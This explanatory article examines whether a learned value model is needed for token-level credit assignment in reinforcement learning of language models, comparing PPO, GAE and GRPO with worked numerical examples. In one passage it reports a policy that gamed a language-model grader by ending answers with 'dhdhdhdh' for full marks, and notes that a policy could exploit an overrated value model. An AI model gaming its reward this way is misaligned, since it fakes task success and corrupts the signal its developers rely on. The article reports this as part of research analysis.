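# Is a learned value model needed for fine-grained credit assignment in reinforcement learning of language models?

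## Reinforcement learning on language models and the credit problem

Reinforcement learning trains a program by scoring the outcomes of its actions and making the actions that led to good scores more likely. Developers of large language models use it after training a model to imitate text. The model responds to a prompt, a grader scores the response, and an update adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. The grader may be a second model that predicts human preferences, a set of unit tests for code, or a short program that checks the final answer to a maths problem against the correct one. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) reproduces an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training and reinforcement learning grew from 5% of the combined compute of Anthropic and OpenAI in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026.

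The grader usually gives a finished response a single number, the *outcome reward*, which is often 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. A response may run to thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words). Only some of them made it right or wrong, and the reward doesn't show which. *Credit assignment* means working out how much each token contributed to the outcome.

The credit assignment problem is older than language models. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, a paper on simulated robots, trace its name to 1961. They present the classical remedy, which is to learn a function that estimates how good a situation is before the delayed reward arrives. For a language model, that function is usually a second large network trained beside the first, and the dispute is over whether developers need it.

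### A response as a chain of decisions

A language model generates text one token at a time. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software samples one and appends it to the text. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a standard decision process. The state $s_t$ is the prompt plus all the tokens so far, and the action $a_t$ is the next token. The next state is $s_t$ with $a_t$ appended, so sampling is the only source of randomness. The reward is zero at every token except the last, which receives the outcome reward $R$.

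The *policy* $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the language model itself, with parameters $\theta$, which assigns a probability to each possible next token. A *response* is one complete output that the policy produces for a prompt. In multi-turn tasks with tools, a response is usually called a *trajectory*, and the state also contains text that the model did not write, such as search results or error messages.

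A coarser description treats the whole response as a single action. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, uses this description. The environment presents a prompt, receives a response, returns a reward and ends the episode.

An invented example shows what hangs on the choice. A small model gets the question: in two rolls of a fair die, what is the chance of at least one six? The right answer is 11/36. The model writes:

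1. Each roll shows a six with probability 1/6.
2. So the chance of at least one six is 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3.
3. But that counts the double six twice, so I must subtract 1/36.
4. 12/36 − 1/36 = 11/36.

The grader checks only the last number and gives a reward of 1, which doesn't show which tokens deserve credit. Step 1 is true, but nearly every attempt would contain it. Step 2 is false, and a response that ended there would have failed. Step 3 corrected the error, and step 4 is arithmetic. But someone could defend step 2, since adding the two probabilities and then subtracting the overlap is a valid method. Settling such disagreements requires a definition of credit.

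### Value and advantage

The *value* of a partial response is the expected final reward if the current policy continues from there:

$$V(s_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[R \mid s_t\right].$$

With 0/1 rewards, the value of a partial response is the chance that the policy will complete it successfully. Anyone with access to the policy can estimate this value by having the policy finish the partial response many times and averaging the rewards. That average is a *Monte Carlo value estimate*. Kazemnejad and colleagues point out that it is easy to obtain for text, because returning to an earlier state only requires re-entering the same text.

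Suppose the model in the example solves the die problem in a quarter of its attempts. The value at the prompt is then 0.25, and it stays at 0.25 after step 1. After step 2 it drops to 0.05, because this model usually stops there and answers 1/3. After step 3 it rises to 0.95.

The *advantage* of a token is how much better it is than the policy's average choice at that point. If $Q(s_t,a_t)$ is the expected reward once the policy has chosen $a_t$, the advantage $A(s_t,a_t)$ is that amount minus $V(s_t)$. In plain text generation, the action determines the next state, so the advantage is the change in value, $V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$, and for the last token it is $R - V(s_t)$. If each step of the example counts as one action, the four advantages are 0, −0.20, +0.90 and +0.05. They add up to 0.75, which is the reward of 1 minus the 0.25 expected at the start.

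These numbers depend on the policy as well as the text. If a model reliably caught its own double counting, its value after step 2 might be 0.24, and the same sentence would barely lower the value. The definition therefore measures how a step changes this policy's chance of success, not whether the step is true.

Large advantages seem to be rare. Kazemnejad and colleagues estimated the chance of success after each step of responses to competition maths problems, and most steps changed that chance little or not at all. In their example response, only one step matters, and the model always finishes correctly after it.

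### The policy-gradient update

All the methods discussed here change the policy by some version of one formula, the policy gradient:

$$g = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right].$$

Moving the parameters in the direction $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ makes token $a_t$ more likely after $s_t$. The advantage $A_t$ weights this term, so a positive advantage makes the token more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and one near zero means the token hardly affects the update. The sum runs over the tokens of a response, and in practice an average over a batch of sampled responses approximates the expectation.

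Nobody knows the true advantages, so every method has to substitute an estimate. The crudest is the reward $R$ itself for every token, which gives the right update on average, for reasons that belong to the next section. The trouble is noise: two batches from the same policy can produce very different updates. Subtracting a *baseline*, a reference amount $b(s_t)$ that depends on the text so far but not on the token about to come, reduces the noise and leaves the average alone. The proof takes one line. Averaged over the tokens the policy might choose, the baseline's contribution is

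$$b(s)\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b(s)\,\nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b(s)\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0,$$

because the probabilities always add up to one. In the die example, a baseline of 0.25 turns a success into +0.75 and a failure into −0.25, so that failures also teach the policy something. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sorts the algorithms in use by how they estimate the advantage and by how they keep each update from going too far. PPO and GRPO have nearly the same answer to the second problem and quite different answers to the first.

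### PPO: clipped updates and a value model

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, developed PPO for simulated robots and Atari games. Applied to a language model, one round goes like this:

1. The current policy generates a batch of responses, and the software records the probability of each token.
2. The grader scores each finished response.
3. A second network, the *value model* or *critic*, predicts the value of every partial response in the batch.
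4. The training code combines rewards and predictions into an advantage for each token.
5. The policy takes one or more gradient steps on the batch, under a limit on how far each token's probability may move.
6. The value model takes its own steps, towards better predictions.

The limit in point 5 gives PPO its name. Generating responses is expensive, so developers like to take several steps on the same batch, but after the first step the policy is no longer the one that produced the data. PPO tracks the drift with the ratio $\rho_t$, the token's probability under the new policy divided by its probability when the old policy produced it, and maximises

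$$\mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\right)\right],$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small number such as 0.2. Take a token that had probability 0.10 when it entered the batch. If its advantage is positive, the updates may raise it to 0.12, and beyond that the token has no further influence. If its advantage is negative, the floor is 0.08. The minimum keeps the limit one-sided. A token with positive advantage whose probability has fallen to 0.07, perhaps as a side effect of changes to other tokens, still pulls the update at full strength. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best run gets 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and −0.39 with no limit at all.

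Clipping has nothing to do with credit, which comes from the value model. In work on language models this is typically a network of about the policy's size, with an output layer that gives one number in place of token probabilities. Developers start it from a copy of an existing model; for InstructGPT, OpenAI's researchers used the reward model. Its training objective is the squared error between its prediction and the return it observed,

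$$\left(V_\phi(s_t) - R\right)^2,$$

with $\phi$ for its parameters. One consequence is easy to miss. A single successful response supplies the target 1 for every one of its partial texts, including the text that ends in the false step 2. The value model can arrive at 0.05 for that state only by seeing many similar mistakes, most of which ended badly. It has no better information about individual steps than the outcome rewards do, and whatever it adds must come from generalising across responses.

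### Generalized advantage estimation and λ

Given value predictions, there are many ways to build an advantage. One can compare the value before a token with the value right after it, or with the value ten tokens later, or with the final reward. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), from the 2015 paper on simulated robots, is a weighted average of all these comparisons. It starts from the one-step differences

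$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_\phi(s_{t+1}) - V_\phi(s_t)$$

and adds them up with shrinking weights:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l \, \delta_{t+l}.$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, which is zero until the last step. The discount on later rewards is $\gamma$, which researchers nearly always set to 1 for language models. The setting that matters is $\lambda$, which is between 0 and 1.

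At $\lambda = 0$ only the first difference remains, so a token's advantage is the predicted value after it minus the predicted value before it. The final reward directly affects only the last token's advantage. Using the value model's own predictions in place of observed rewards is called *bootstrapping*. At $\lambda = 1$ the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving $R - V_\phi(s_t)$, the observed reward minus a baseline. The table shows these calculations for the die example, assuming that the value model is exactly right and that each step is one action.

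| Step | Value before | Value after | Advantage, λ = 0 | Advantage, λ = 0.5 | Advantage, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Chance of a six is 1/6 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | +0.13 | +0.75 |
| 2. False sum, 1/3 | 0.25 | 0.05 | −0.20 | +0.26 | +0.75 |
| 3. Correction | 0.05 | 0.95 | +0.90 | +0.93 | +0.95 |
| 4. Final arithmetic | 0.95 | end, reward 1 | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.05 |

In the table, the false sum gets a negative advantage only at λ = 0. At λ = 0.5, the later rescue already outweighs it. At λ = 1, no token of a successful response can get a negative advantage, however good the value model is, because a chance of success can't exceed 1. PPO at λ = 1 therefore rewards the false sum in this response, although training still discourages it in the long run because most responses that contain it fail. The value of λ matters when interpreting experiments, since "PPO with token-level credit" can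 refer to either λ = 0 or λ = 1. Kazemnejad and colleagues tried values from 0.95 to 1 for their PPO runs on maths problems and found that 1 worked best.

Bootstrapping can mislead training when the value model is wrong. Suppose the model rates the text after step 2 at 0.50 when the true value is 0.05. At λ = 0 the false step now gets +0.25, and collecting more responses does not help because the error is in the prediction. This kind of error is called bias, as opposed to variance, which is scatter that averages out with more samples. At λ = 1 the same prediction serves only as a baseline. A poor baseline reduces variance less than an accurate one would, but it leaves the average update correct. Schulman and colleagues (2015) considered bias worse than variance because more samples can compensate for high variance, whereas bias can lead training to a poor policy even with unlimited samples.

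The effect of λ depends on the length of the response. For a token with 1,000 others still to come, λ = 0.99 multiplies the last difference, which contains the actual reward, by about 0.00004. Even λ = 0.99 therefore amounts to nearly pure bootstrapping at the start of a long response. In *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) therefore follow earlier work and tie λ to the response length $L$, with $\lambda = 1 - 1/(\alpha L)$. This keeps the reward's weight at the first token near $e^{-1/\alpha}$ for any length, which is about 0.14 for α = 0.5 and 0.51 for α = 1.5. They also train the value model towards the final reward, as with λ = 1, and bootstrap only when they compute the policy's advantages.

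### GRPO: the group as baseline

GRPO comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose researchers dropped the value model, mainly for its cost and the difficulty of making it accurate at every token. They kept PPO's clipped update and took the baseline from other responses to the same prompt. For each prompt the policy generates a group of $G$ responses (64 in their own run), and the grader scores them. Response $i$ then gets

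$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

and every token in the response takes this same number as its advantage.

Here is a group of four for the die question. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43.

| Response | Answer | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage of every token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: false sum, then the correction | 11/36 | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
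| B: false sum, stops there | 1/3 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| C: correct chance of no six (25/36), then a slip in the subtraction | 9/36 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| D: multiplies 1/6 by 1/6 | 1/36 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

The false sum appears in both A and B, so the update makes it more likely because of A and less likely because of B. Response C contains the neatest route to the answer, but all of it gets −0.58 because of one bad subtraction. The problem is more obvious in long tasks. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, describes an agent that makes one wrong tool call at its third turn and then takes dozens of sensible actions, which all get the same penalty as the error.

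The formula has two side effects that come up again in experiments. First, when all responses in a group succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing. Second, dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts where nearly all responses get the same result. With two successes in four, each success has an advantage of +1, compared with +1.73 for the lone success above. A variant called Dr. GRPO skips the division and uses the column of plain differences. RLOO, a related method, subtracts the mean of the *other* responses, which is equivalent to Dr. GRPO up to a constant factor.

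### The two halves of the question

Whether fine-grained credit assignment needs a learned value model involves two questions. The first is whether training needs credit finer than the whole response. An experiment could test this by training one policy with a single advantage shared by every token of a response and another with separate advantages for separate steps, then checking whether the first ends up worse or needs more computation to get equally far. If finer credit does help, the second question is whether it has to come from a learned value model.

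Fine-grained credit can come from sources other than a learned value model. Monte Carlo estimates give the value of any partial response but require extra sampling. *DeepSeekMath* includes a version of GRPO in which a separate model scores each reasoning step, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from that token onward. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) lists GRPO-λ, which also has no value model and uses the policy's own token probabilities to spread credit unevenly over tokens.

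Some researchers hold that finer credit is necessary and that only a value model can supply it with a practical amount of computation. Others think response-level rewards are enough, in which case the source of finer credit hardly matters. A third group wants to assign credit to steps without a value model. Comparing PPO with GRPO cannot settle the disagreement, because a value model both distinguishes between tokens and supplies a baseline that makes the whole update less noisy, and PPO might perform better because of the baseline alone.

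Developers have gone back and forth on using value models. InstructGPT used PPO with a value model in March 2022. GRPO appeared in February 2024, and DeepSeek used it for its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. Open-source developers then largely abandoned value models, according to *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026). Some returned to them in 2026, including the developers of the language model GLM-5.2. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training with one response per prompt, which leaves no group to average over and therefore, according to the paper, requires a good value model. *FlashREINFORCE*, from November 2026, also uses one response per prompt but has no value model. It subtracts the mean reward of the whole batch instead, and its results stay within half a percentage point of a group baseline.

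## What a single final reward teaches, and what finer credit adds

When a response gets a sum wrong, corrects it and reaches the right answer, GRPO reinforces the wrong sum as strongly as the correction. This misplaced credit averages out over many responses, because weighting each token by the final reward, by the reward minus a baseline, or by the token's true advantage gives the same update on average. Much of the dispute over value models depends on this equivalence.

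### Three weights with one average

Training tries to raise the expected reward $J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,R(y)$, where the sum runs over every possible response $y$ to a prompt. The parameters affect only the probabilities. Since $\nabla \pi = \pi\,\nabla \log \pi$, and the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities,

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[R \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t R\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right].$$

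Giving every token the whole reward yields the correct gradient on average. Subtracting a baseline $b(s_t)$ doesn't change this average, because the probabilities of the possible next tokens always add up to one.

For the true advantage, take a single token and compute the average in two stages. First hold the text $s_t$ and the token $a_t$ fixed and average over everything that might follow. Write $u_t$ for the factor $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$. It doesn't depend on what follows, so only the reward changes, and its average is by definition $Q(s_t, a_t)$. Then average over the text and the token:

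$$\mathbb{E}\left[R\,u_t\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[Q(s_t,a_t)\,u_t\right].$$

Subtracting $V(s_t)$ as a baseline turns $Q$ into the advantage $A$.

The false sum in the die problem is a numerical example of this. The chance of success is 0.25 before that step and 0.05 after it, so the step's true advantage is −0.20. With a baseline of 0.25, a response-level advantage gives the step +0.75 in the one response in twenty that recovers and −0.25 in the other nineteen. The average is 0.05 × 0.75 − 0.95 × 0.25 = −0.20, which matches the true advantage even though the false sum is rewarded in the response that recovers.

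Schulman and colleagues list six such interchangeable weights and show that a weight does not bias the average gradient if it is an unbiased estimate of $Q$ minus some function of what came before the token. So a poor value model does not bias the average gradient at λ = 1, but it can at λ = 0.

*Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (He, Xia and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to token-level rewards that nobody can observe. Suppose each token has its own true reward, but the grader reports only the total. At token $t$, the rewards of all earlier tokens are already fixed, so they act as a baseline and drop out of the average gradient. That leaves the reward from token $t$ onward, which is what a trainer who could see every token's reward would have used. The total therefore gives an unbiased gradient even if the trainer never learns how it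 divides among the tokens.

Two limits on this theorem matter for the dispute. First, it requires the response-level reward to equal the sum of the token rewards (with discounting, if any). A grader that looks only for 11/36 doesn't check whether each step was true, so the theorem doesn't help a developer who cares about sound reasoning for its own sake, which is a different objective. Second, He and colleagues count an algorithm as capable of "token-level modeling" if its gradient is an unbiased estimate of the true one, so an algorithm that multiplies every token of a response by the same number qualifies. This definition is consistent, but it leaves out how many responses must be averaged before the estimate is useful, and that number can differ enormously between methods.

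### A thousand tokens that don't matter

Suppose a policy first makes a choice that is equally likely to be good or bad. It then generates 1,000 tokens, each a 50/50 choice between two words that do not affect the result, and closes the response with a fixed end marker. The grader passes the response with probability 0.9 if the first choice was good and 0.1 if it was bad.

Each of the 1,001 choices has its own parameter $\theta$, which starts at 0, and the policy picks the first option with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. At the start, the derivative of the log-probability of the chosen option is +0.5 if the policy picks the first option and −0.5 if it picks the second. For the first choice, the first option is the good one.

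With the raw reward as weight, the average gradient on the first choice is

$$0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 \;-\; 0.5 \times 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.2.$$

Subtracting a baseline of 0.5 again gives an average gradient of 0.2. Using the true advantages, +0.4 for the good option and −0.4 for the bad one, also gives 0.2, because each advantage has the same sign as the derivative it multiplies and both products are 0.2. On the irrelevant tokens, the average gradient is zero under every scheme, as it should be.

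What differs is the scatter around these averages. An irrelevant token's derivative is +0.5 or −0.5 regardless of the reward, so its variance is 0.25 times the average squared weight:

- The raw reward is 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. Its average square is 0.5, and the variance is 0.125.
- One response-level advantage, $R - 0.5$, is always +0.5 or −0.5. The variance is 0.0625.
- A perfect value model at λ = 1 gives $R - 0.9$ after a good first choice and $R - 0.1$ after a bad one. The average square is 0.09 in both cases, and the variance is 0.0225.
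- At λ = 0, the same perfect value model gives each irrelevant token the change in value across it. That change is zero, and so is the variance.

The *noise scale* measures these variances relative to the signal. It is the variance of a gradient estimated from one response, summed over all parameters, divided by the squared length of the average gradient, which here is 0.2², or 0.04. For the response-level advantage, the irrelevant tokens contribute 62.5 to the summed variance and the first choice contributes 0.0225, so the noise scale is 62.52 / 0.04, or about 1,560.

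| Weight on each token | Average gradient, first choice | Variance per irrelevant token | Noise scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw reward | 0.2 | 0.125 | about 3,130 |
| Reward minus 0.5 (response-level advantage) | 0.2 | 0.0625 | about 1,560 |
| Perfect value model, λ = 1 | 0.2 | 0.0225 | about 560 |
| Perfect value model, λ = 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

Averaging over a batch of responses divides the variance by the batch size, so with response-level advantages it takes about 1,560 responses to bring the noise down to the size of the signal. With exact values at λ = 0, a single response gives the exact gradient.

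The last position is the end marker, where the advantage is the reward minus the predicted value, even at λ = 0. The policy has no choice there, so this advantage affects no parameter. If the thousandth word were the last position instead, its advantage would have a variance of 0.0225, and the noise scale would be about 0.6.

In the first three rows, the noise scale depends mainly on length, and doubling the number of irrelevant tokens would nearly double it. Wei and colleagues show why in a short proof that applies generally. Whatever text came before, the expected derivative of the next token's log-probability is zero, so the contributions of different positions are uncorrelated and their variances add. For rewards between 0 and 1, they derive an upper bound on the variance that grows in proportion to the number of tokens.

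### When the value model is wrong

Now let the value model make one mistake. It still rates the text after a good first choice at 0.90, but it rates the text after a bad one at 0.95 instead of 0.10. At λ = 0 the first choice's average gradient depends only on the gap between these two predictions:

$$0.25 \times (0.90 - 0.95) = -0.0125.$$

The gradient has the wrong sign, so training makes the bad choice more likely. A larger batch only makes the policy move more reliably in the wrong direction.

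At λ = 1 the average stays at 0.2, because the first choice's advantage is the observed reward minus a prediction made before the choice. The mistake adds noise instead. After a bad first choice, the irrelevant tokens now get $R - 0.95$, which is usually −0.95, and the noise scale rises from 560 to about 2,820. That is worse than using one advantage for the whole response. *Le Critique* (2026), by Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, similarly warns that in language models an imperfectly trained baseline keeps the gradient unbiased but may make it noisier.

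When λ is between the two extremes, the reward reaches the first choice with a weight of λ¹⁰⁰¹. The next table gives the noise scale with an exact value model and the first choice's average gradient with the mistaken model.

| λ | Noise scale, exact values | Average gradient on the first choice, bad branch overrated |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.0125 |
| 0.99 | about 28 | −0.0125 |
| 0.999 | about 240 | +0.066 |
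| 1 | about 560 | +0.2 |

With this mistake, training favours the good choice only if λ exceeds about 0.997. Under the length-dependent rule that Qi and colleagues use, the average gradient would have the right sign, but it would be only about a twelfth of its true size with α = 0.5 and about half with α = 1.5. The table also shows why a lower λ may be worth the risk, since λ = 0.99 cuts the noise scale to a twentieth of its level at λ = 1 if the values are exact.

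At λ = 0, a value model's errors are harmful only when they differ between the tokens available at the same point. If the value model had overrated both branches by the same amount, the gap between them and the gradient would not have changed. Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter show more generally, in *Variance Reduction Techniques for Gradient Estimates in Reinforcement Learning*, that a value function can differ from the true one without causing any bias, and they construct a case in which a false value function gives a better estimate than the true one. A value model could be off by the same 0.3 on every text and still credit tokens perfectly, while another with a much smaller average error might rank two continuations in the wrong order.

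### What the example leaves out

The separate parameters are the most artificial part of this example. With them, the irrelevant noise would hardly matter in practice. The first choice's parameter receives 0.2 on average with a variance of 0.0225, so a handful of responses would be enough to train it, while the other thousand parameters would drift without affecting the reward. But a language model uses the same parameters at every position, so an update that makes one irrelevant word more likely also changes the probabilities at other positions, including the one that matters. Sharing can also help, since many prompts may call for the same good choice and their gradients then reinforce each other. The noise also does damage if every update has a fixed length, as in the simulated control tasks of Wei and colleagues, because most of each step is then random movement.

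The example also favors the value model at λ = 1 by putting the decisive choice first. If that choice came last, after the thousand irrelevant words, the chance of success would be 0.5 throughout those words. A perfect value model at λ = 1 would then subtract 0.5 from the reward, exactly as the response-level baseline does, so the noise scale would return to 1,560 and the value model would provide no benefit. At λ = 0 the noise scale would still be zero. A baseline can remove only the part of the outcome that the text so far has settled, whereas the change in value across a token also excludes what later tokens will decide.

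In a real response, the "chance" of success depends mostly on those later tokens. After a good opening, the policy may still fail because of an arithmetic slip 800 tokens later, and that slip has its own advantage. Exact credit at λ = 0 would therefore still leave some noise, because different responses contain different decisive tokens and none contains them all.

Clipping and reused data change the mathematics behind the equal-average result, which assumes that the policy being updated also generated the responses. In practice the two policies differ, partly because developers take several steps on one batch. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, also point out that separate programs usually handle generation and training, and that these can assign different probabilities to a token even with identical parameters. Training code corrects for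 the difference with the same kind of probability ratio that PPO uses.

If the code applies that ratio token by token and leaves it unclipped, the final reward can still replace the advantage without changing the average. The average is then the gradient of an approximate objective, which is accurate only while the new policy stays close to the one that generated the data. Clipping the ratio breaks the result. Suppose two words each had probability 0.5 under the old policy and now have 0.8 and 0.2. The ratios are 1.6 and 0.4, the derivatives are +0.2 and −0.8, and a baseline's contribution cancels:

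$$0.5 \times 1.6 \times 0.2 \;-\; 0.5 \times 0.4 \times 0.8 = 0.$$

Clipping the ratios to 1.2 and 0.8 makes the sum −0.2, so subtracting a baseline $b$ now shifts the average update by $0.2b$. Han and Hu show that GRPO's group mean generally introduces bias when ratios are clipped, and they propose also subtracting the average of the ratio-weighted derivative, which restores the cancellation. PPO's one-sided clip has a related problem because the baseline can change the sign of the advantage, and that sign determines whether a clipped token contributes to the update.

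Common optimisers such as AdamW weaken the link further because they rescale the gradient separately for each parameter. These caveats don't reverse the ranking in the example, but the noise scale is at best a rough guide to how fast a language model learns.

### Two jobs for one value model

A value model can do two jobs in these calculations. In the baseline job, it predicts the value of the text *before* a token, and the training code subtracts that prediction from the observed reward. In the crediting job, it also predicts the value of the text *after* the token, and the training code uses this prediction in place of some or all of the observed reward (bootstrapping). The value model does only the baseline job at λ = 1 and does both jobs at any lower λ.

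*Policy Gradient Methods*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook on reinforcement learning, makes the same distinction. A prediction made before an action cannot be used to assess that action, and the chapter uses "critic" only for a value function that is used to assess it. Language-model researchers use the word more loosely, and most would call PPO's value model a critic even at λ = 1.

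Greensmith and colleagues analyse errors in a baseline separately from errors in a value function that stands in for the reward. An imperfect baseline adds variance equal to a weighted squared distance between it and the best possible baseline, and more data reduces this extra variance. When a value function stands in for the reward, their bound on the error has a second term, the squared bias, which more data does not change.

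Training the value model on observed rewards doesn't remove this bias. In the 2018 printing of their textbook, quoted in the lecture slides *Being Actor-Critic*, Sutton and Barto blamed bias solely on value functions that learn from their own later predictions. They revised the chapter to say that the policy's gradient would be biased even if the value function had learned from complete returns. The correction matters for language models because Qi and colleagues, among others, train the value model on final rewards and then bootstrap when they compute the policy's advantages. Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison avoid the problem by setting λ to 1 both when they train the value model and when they compute advantages, so their value model serves only as a baseline.

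Even at λ = 1, advantages differ from token to token, which can look like fine-grained credit. In a successful response from the thousand-token example, the good first choice gets +0.5 and each irrelevant word after it gets +0.1. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *TPPO* that at λ = 1 the gap between two neighbouring tokens' advantages is exactly the predicted change in value across the first token. They conclude that a value model that gets the sign of this change wrong reverses the two tokens' relative credit. This is true for a single response, but the reversal cancels when averaged over many responses, because any prediction made before a token is a valid baseline for it. The wrong sign still adds noise at λ = 1, and at λ = 0 its effect would not average out.

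The two jobs also require different things of the value model. Suppose a value model has learned only how hard each prompt is, so it rates every text in the thousand-token example at 0.5. As a baseline, it matches the group mean, with a noise scale of 1,560, and needs only one response per prompt. But at λ = 0 it always gives the first choice an advantage of zero, so the policy learns nothing.

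## The case for a learned value model

Defenders of value models mainly want them for credit assignment. *VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) states the position most plainly, arguing that training with a value model has a "higher performance ceiling" than training without one, provided developers can get the value model to work. The paper argues that a value model traces the effect of each action, that its estimates are less noisy than observed rewards, and that its lessons from one response carry over to others. Defenders also commonly argue that a value model needs only one response per prompt, and that methods built on value models learn faster in games and robotics.

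### The early default

Researchers credited single tokens this way well before chatbots. In *An Actor-Critic Algorithm for Sequence Prediction*, Bahdanau, Brakel and colleagues (2016) trained small translation networks with a critic that predicted the finished translation's score for every candidate next token. They showed the critic the correct translation, which is harmless because the critic is used only in training. One version updated the translator from the critic's predictions, and another used the critic only as a baseline for the observed score. On 153,000 German–English sentence pairs, the baseline version did slightly better, scoring 22.2 against 21.7 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation. On more than 12 million English–French pairs, the version that used the critic's predictions directly did better, scoring 30.9 against 29.8. They suspected that the baseline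 version's noisier updates had helped on the small dataset by preventing overfitting.

By 2022, PPO with a value model was the standard method for training on human preferences. OpenAI's researchers adopted it for InstructGPT from earlier work on summarisation. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, they initialised the value model from a reward model with 6 billion parameters, even though their largest policy had 175 billion. A 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable in training, which made it less suitable as a value model. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) say the PPO recipe is attractive because it assigns credit to individual tokens.

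InstructGPT's value model also had to predict more than a final score. Training penalised the model at every token for drifting from its behaviour before reinforcement learning, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that value models in such training usually predict the return with these penalties subtracted. With a 0/1 grader and no penalty, the value model has only the final result to predict.

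### One score for thousands of decisions

In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, complained that uniform credit reinforces the wrong steps in a successful attempt. He called this "sucking supervision through a straw". Shan and colleagues object that uniform credit also penalises the correct early steps of a failed attempt.

This misplaced credit averages out over many responses, so the complaint is about how many responses training needs. Karpathy himself calls the problem noise. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, expects value functions to become common, but he concedes in Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* (2025) that developers could achieve the same things without them, only more slowly. Saying that value functions speed up training is a weaker claim than saying that they improve the best performance it can reach,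 although the two effects are hard to tell apart when the training budget is limited.

A value model can fix the problem within a single response only if λ is low, and Yue and colleagues use a low λ. They introduced the length-dependent rule for λ that Qi and colleagues later used, and they set α to 0.05. The final reward then reaches the first token with a weight of about $e^{-20}$, or two billionths, so an early token's credit comes almost entirely from predicted changes in value over roughly the next twentieth of the response.

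A 0/1 reward also carries little information. It provides at most one bit, and only 0.08 bits on average if the policy succeeds once in a hundred attempts, regardless of the response's length. In *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning*, Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2026) add that this also affects the value model, because partial texts from the same response get nearly the same training target even when one is much closer to a solution. A value model can compensate by generalising across responses, drawing on what it learned in pretraining, or using privileged information, such as the correct translation in the 2016 experiments or, in Manvi and colleagues' work, other graded responses to the same prompt.

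Sutskever's own argument is that a value model lets a policy learn from a mistake without waiting for the final outcome. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong. Similarly, a model that gives up on an approach after a thousand steps of reasoning could get a signal then, long before it submits an answer. Ordinary PPO for language models provides only part of this benefit, because it uses the value model's predictions only after the policy has finished its response. The credit is finer, but generation takes as much compute as before. Patel objected, citing DeepSeek's paper on its R1 model, that the value of a half-finished attempt may be too hard to learn, since a programmer often follows a wrong idea and then backs out of it. Sutskever replied that this showed a lack of faith in deep learning.

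Developers could instead ask another language model to grade each step. Karpathy said that when his team used a language model to grade solutions to maths problems, the policy learned to write answers that trailed off into "dhdhdhdh", which got full marks. Shan and colleagues consider value models safer, because value estimates act as a baseline and leave the training objective unchanged on average. This holds at λ = 1, but at the λ that Yue and colleagues use, a policy can gain by writing text that the value model overrates, at least until new outcomes correct the value model.

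### Shared experience and single responses

A value model can apply what it learned from one prompt to another. If it was trained on hundreds of responses to card and dice problems that added the probabilities of overlapping events and then failed, it can assign a lower value to the same step in a new problem before the grader has scored any response to that problem. GRPO computes its group mean only from the current rewards for one prompt and doesn't keep them for the next time it samples that prompt.

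Estimating the baseline from scratch for each prompt adds little variance. If each response in a group of eight is compared with the mean of the other seven, the advantage has only one-seventh more variance than it would with the policy's exact success rate as the baseline. The policy also generalizes across prompts under any method. Pooling data across prompts, as a learned value model does, therefore matters most for evaluating parts of a response, which can't be done with the mean of a group of any size.

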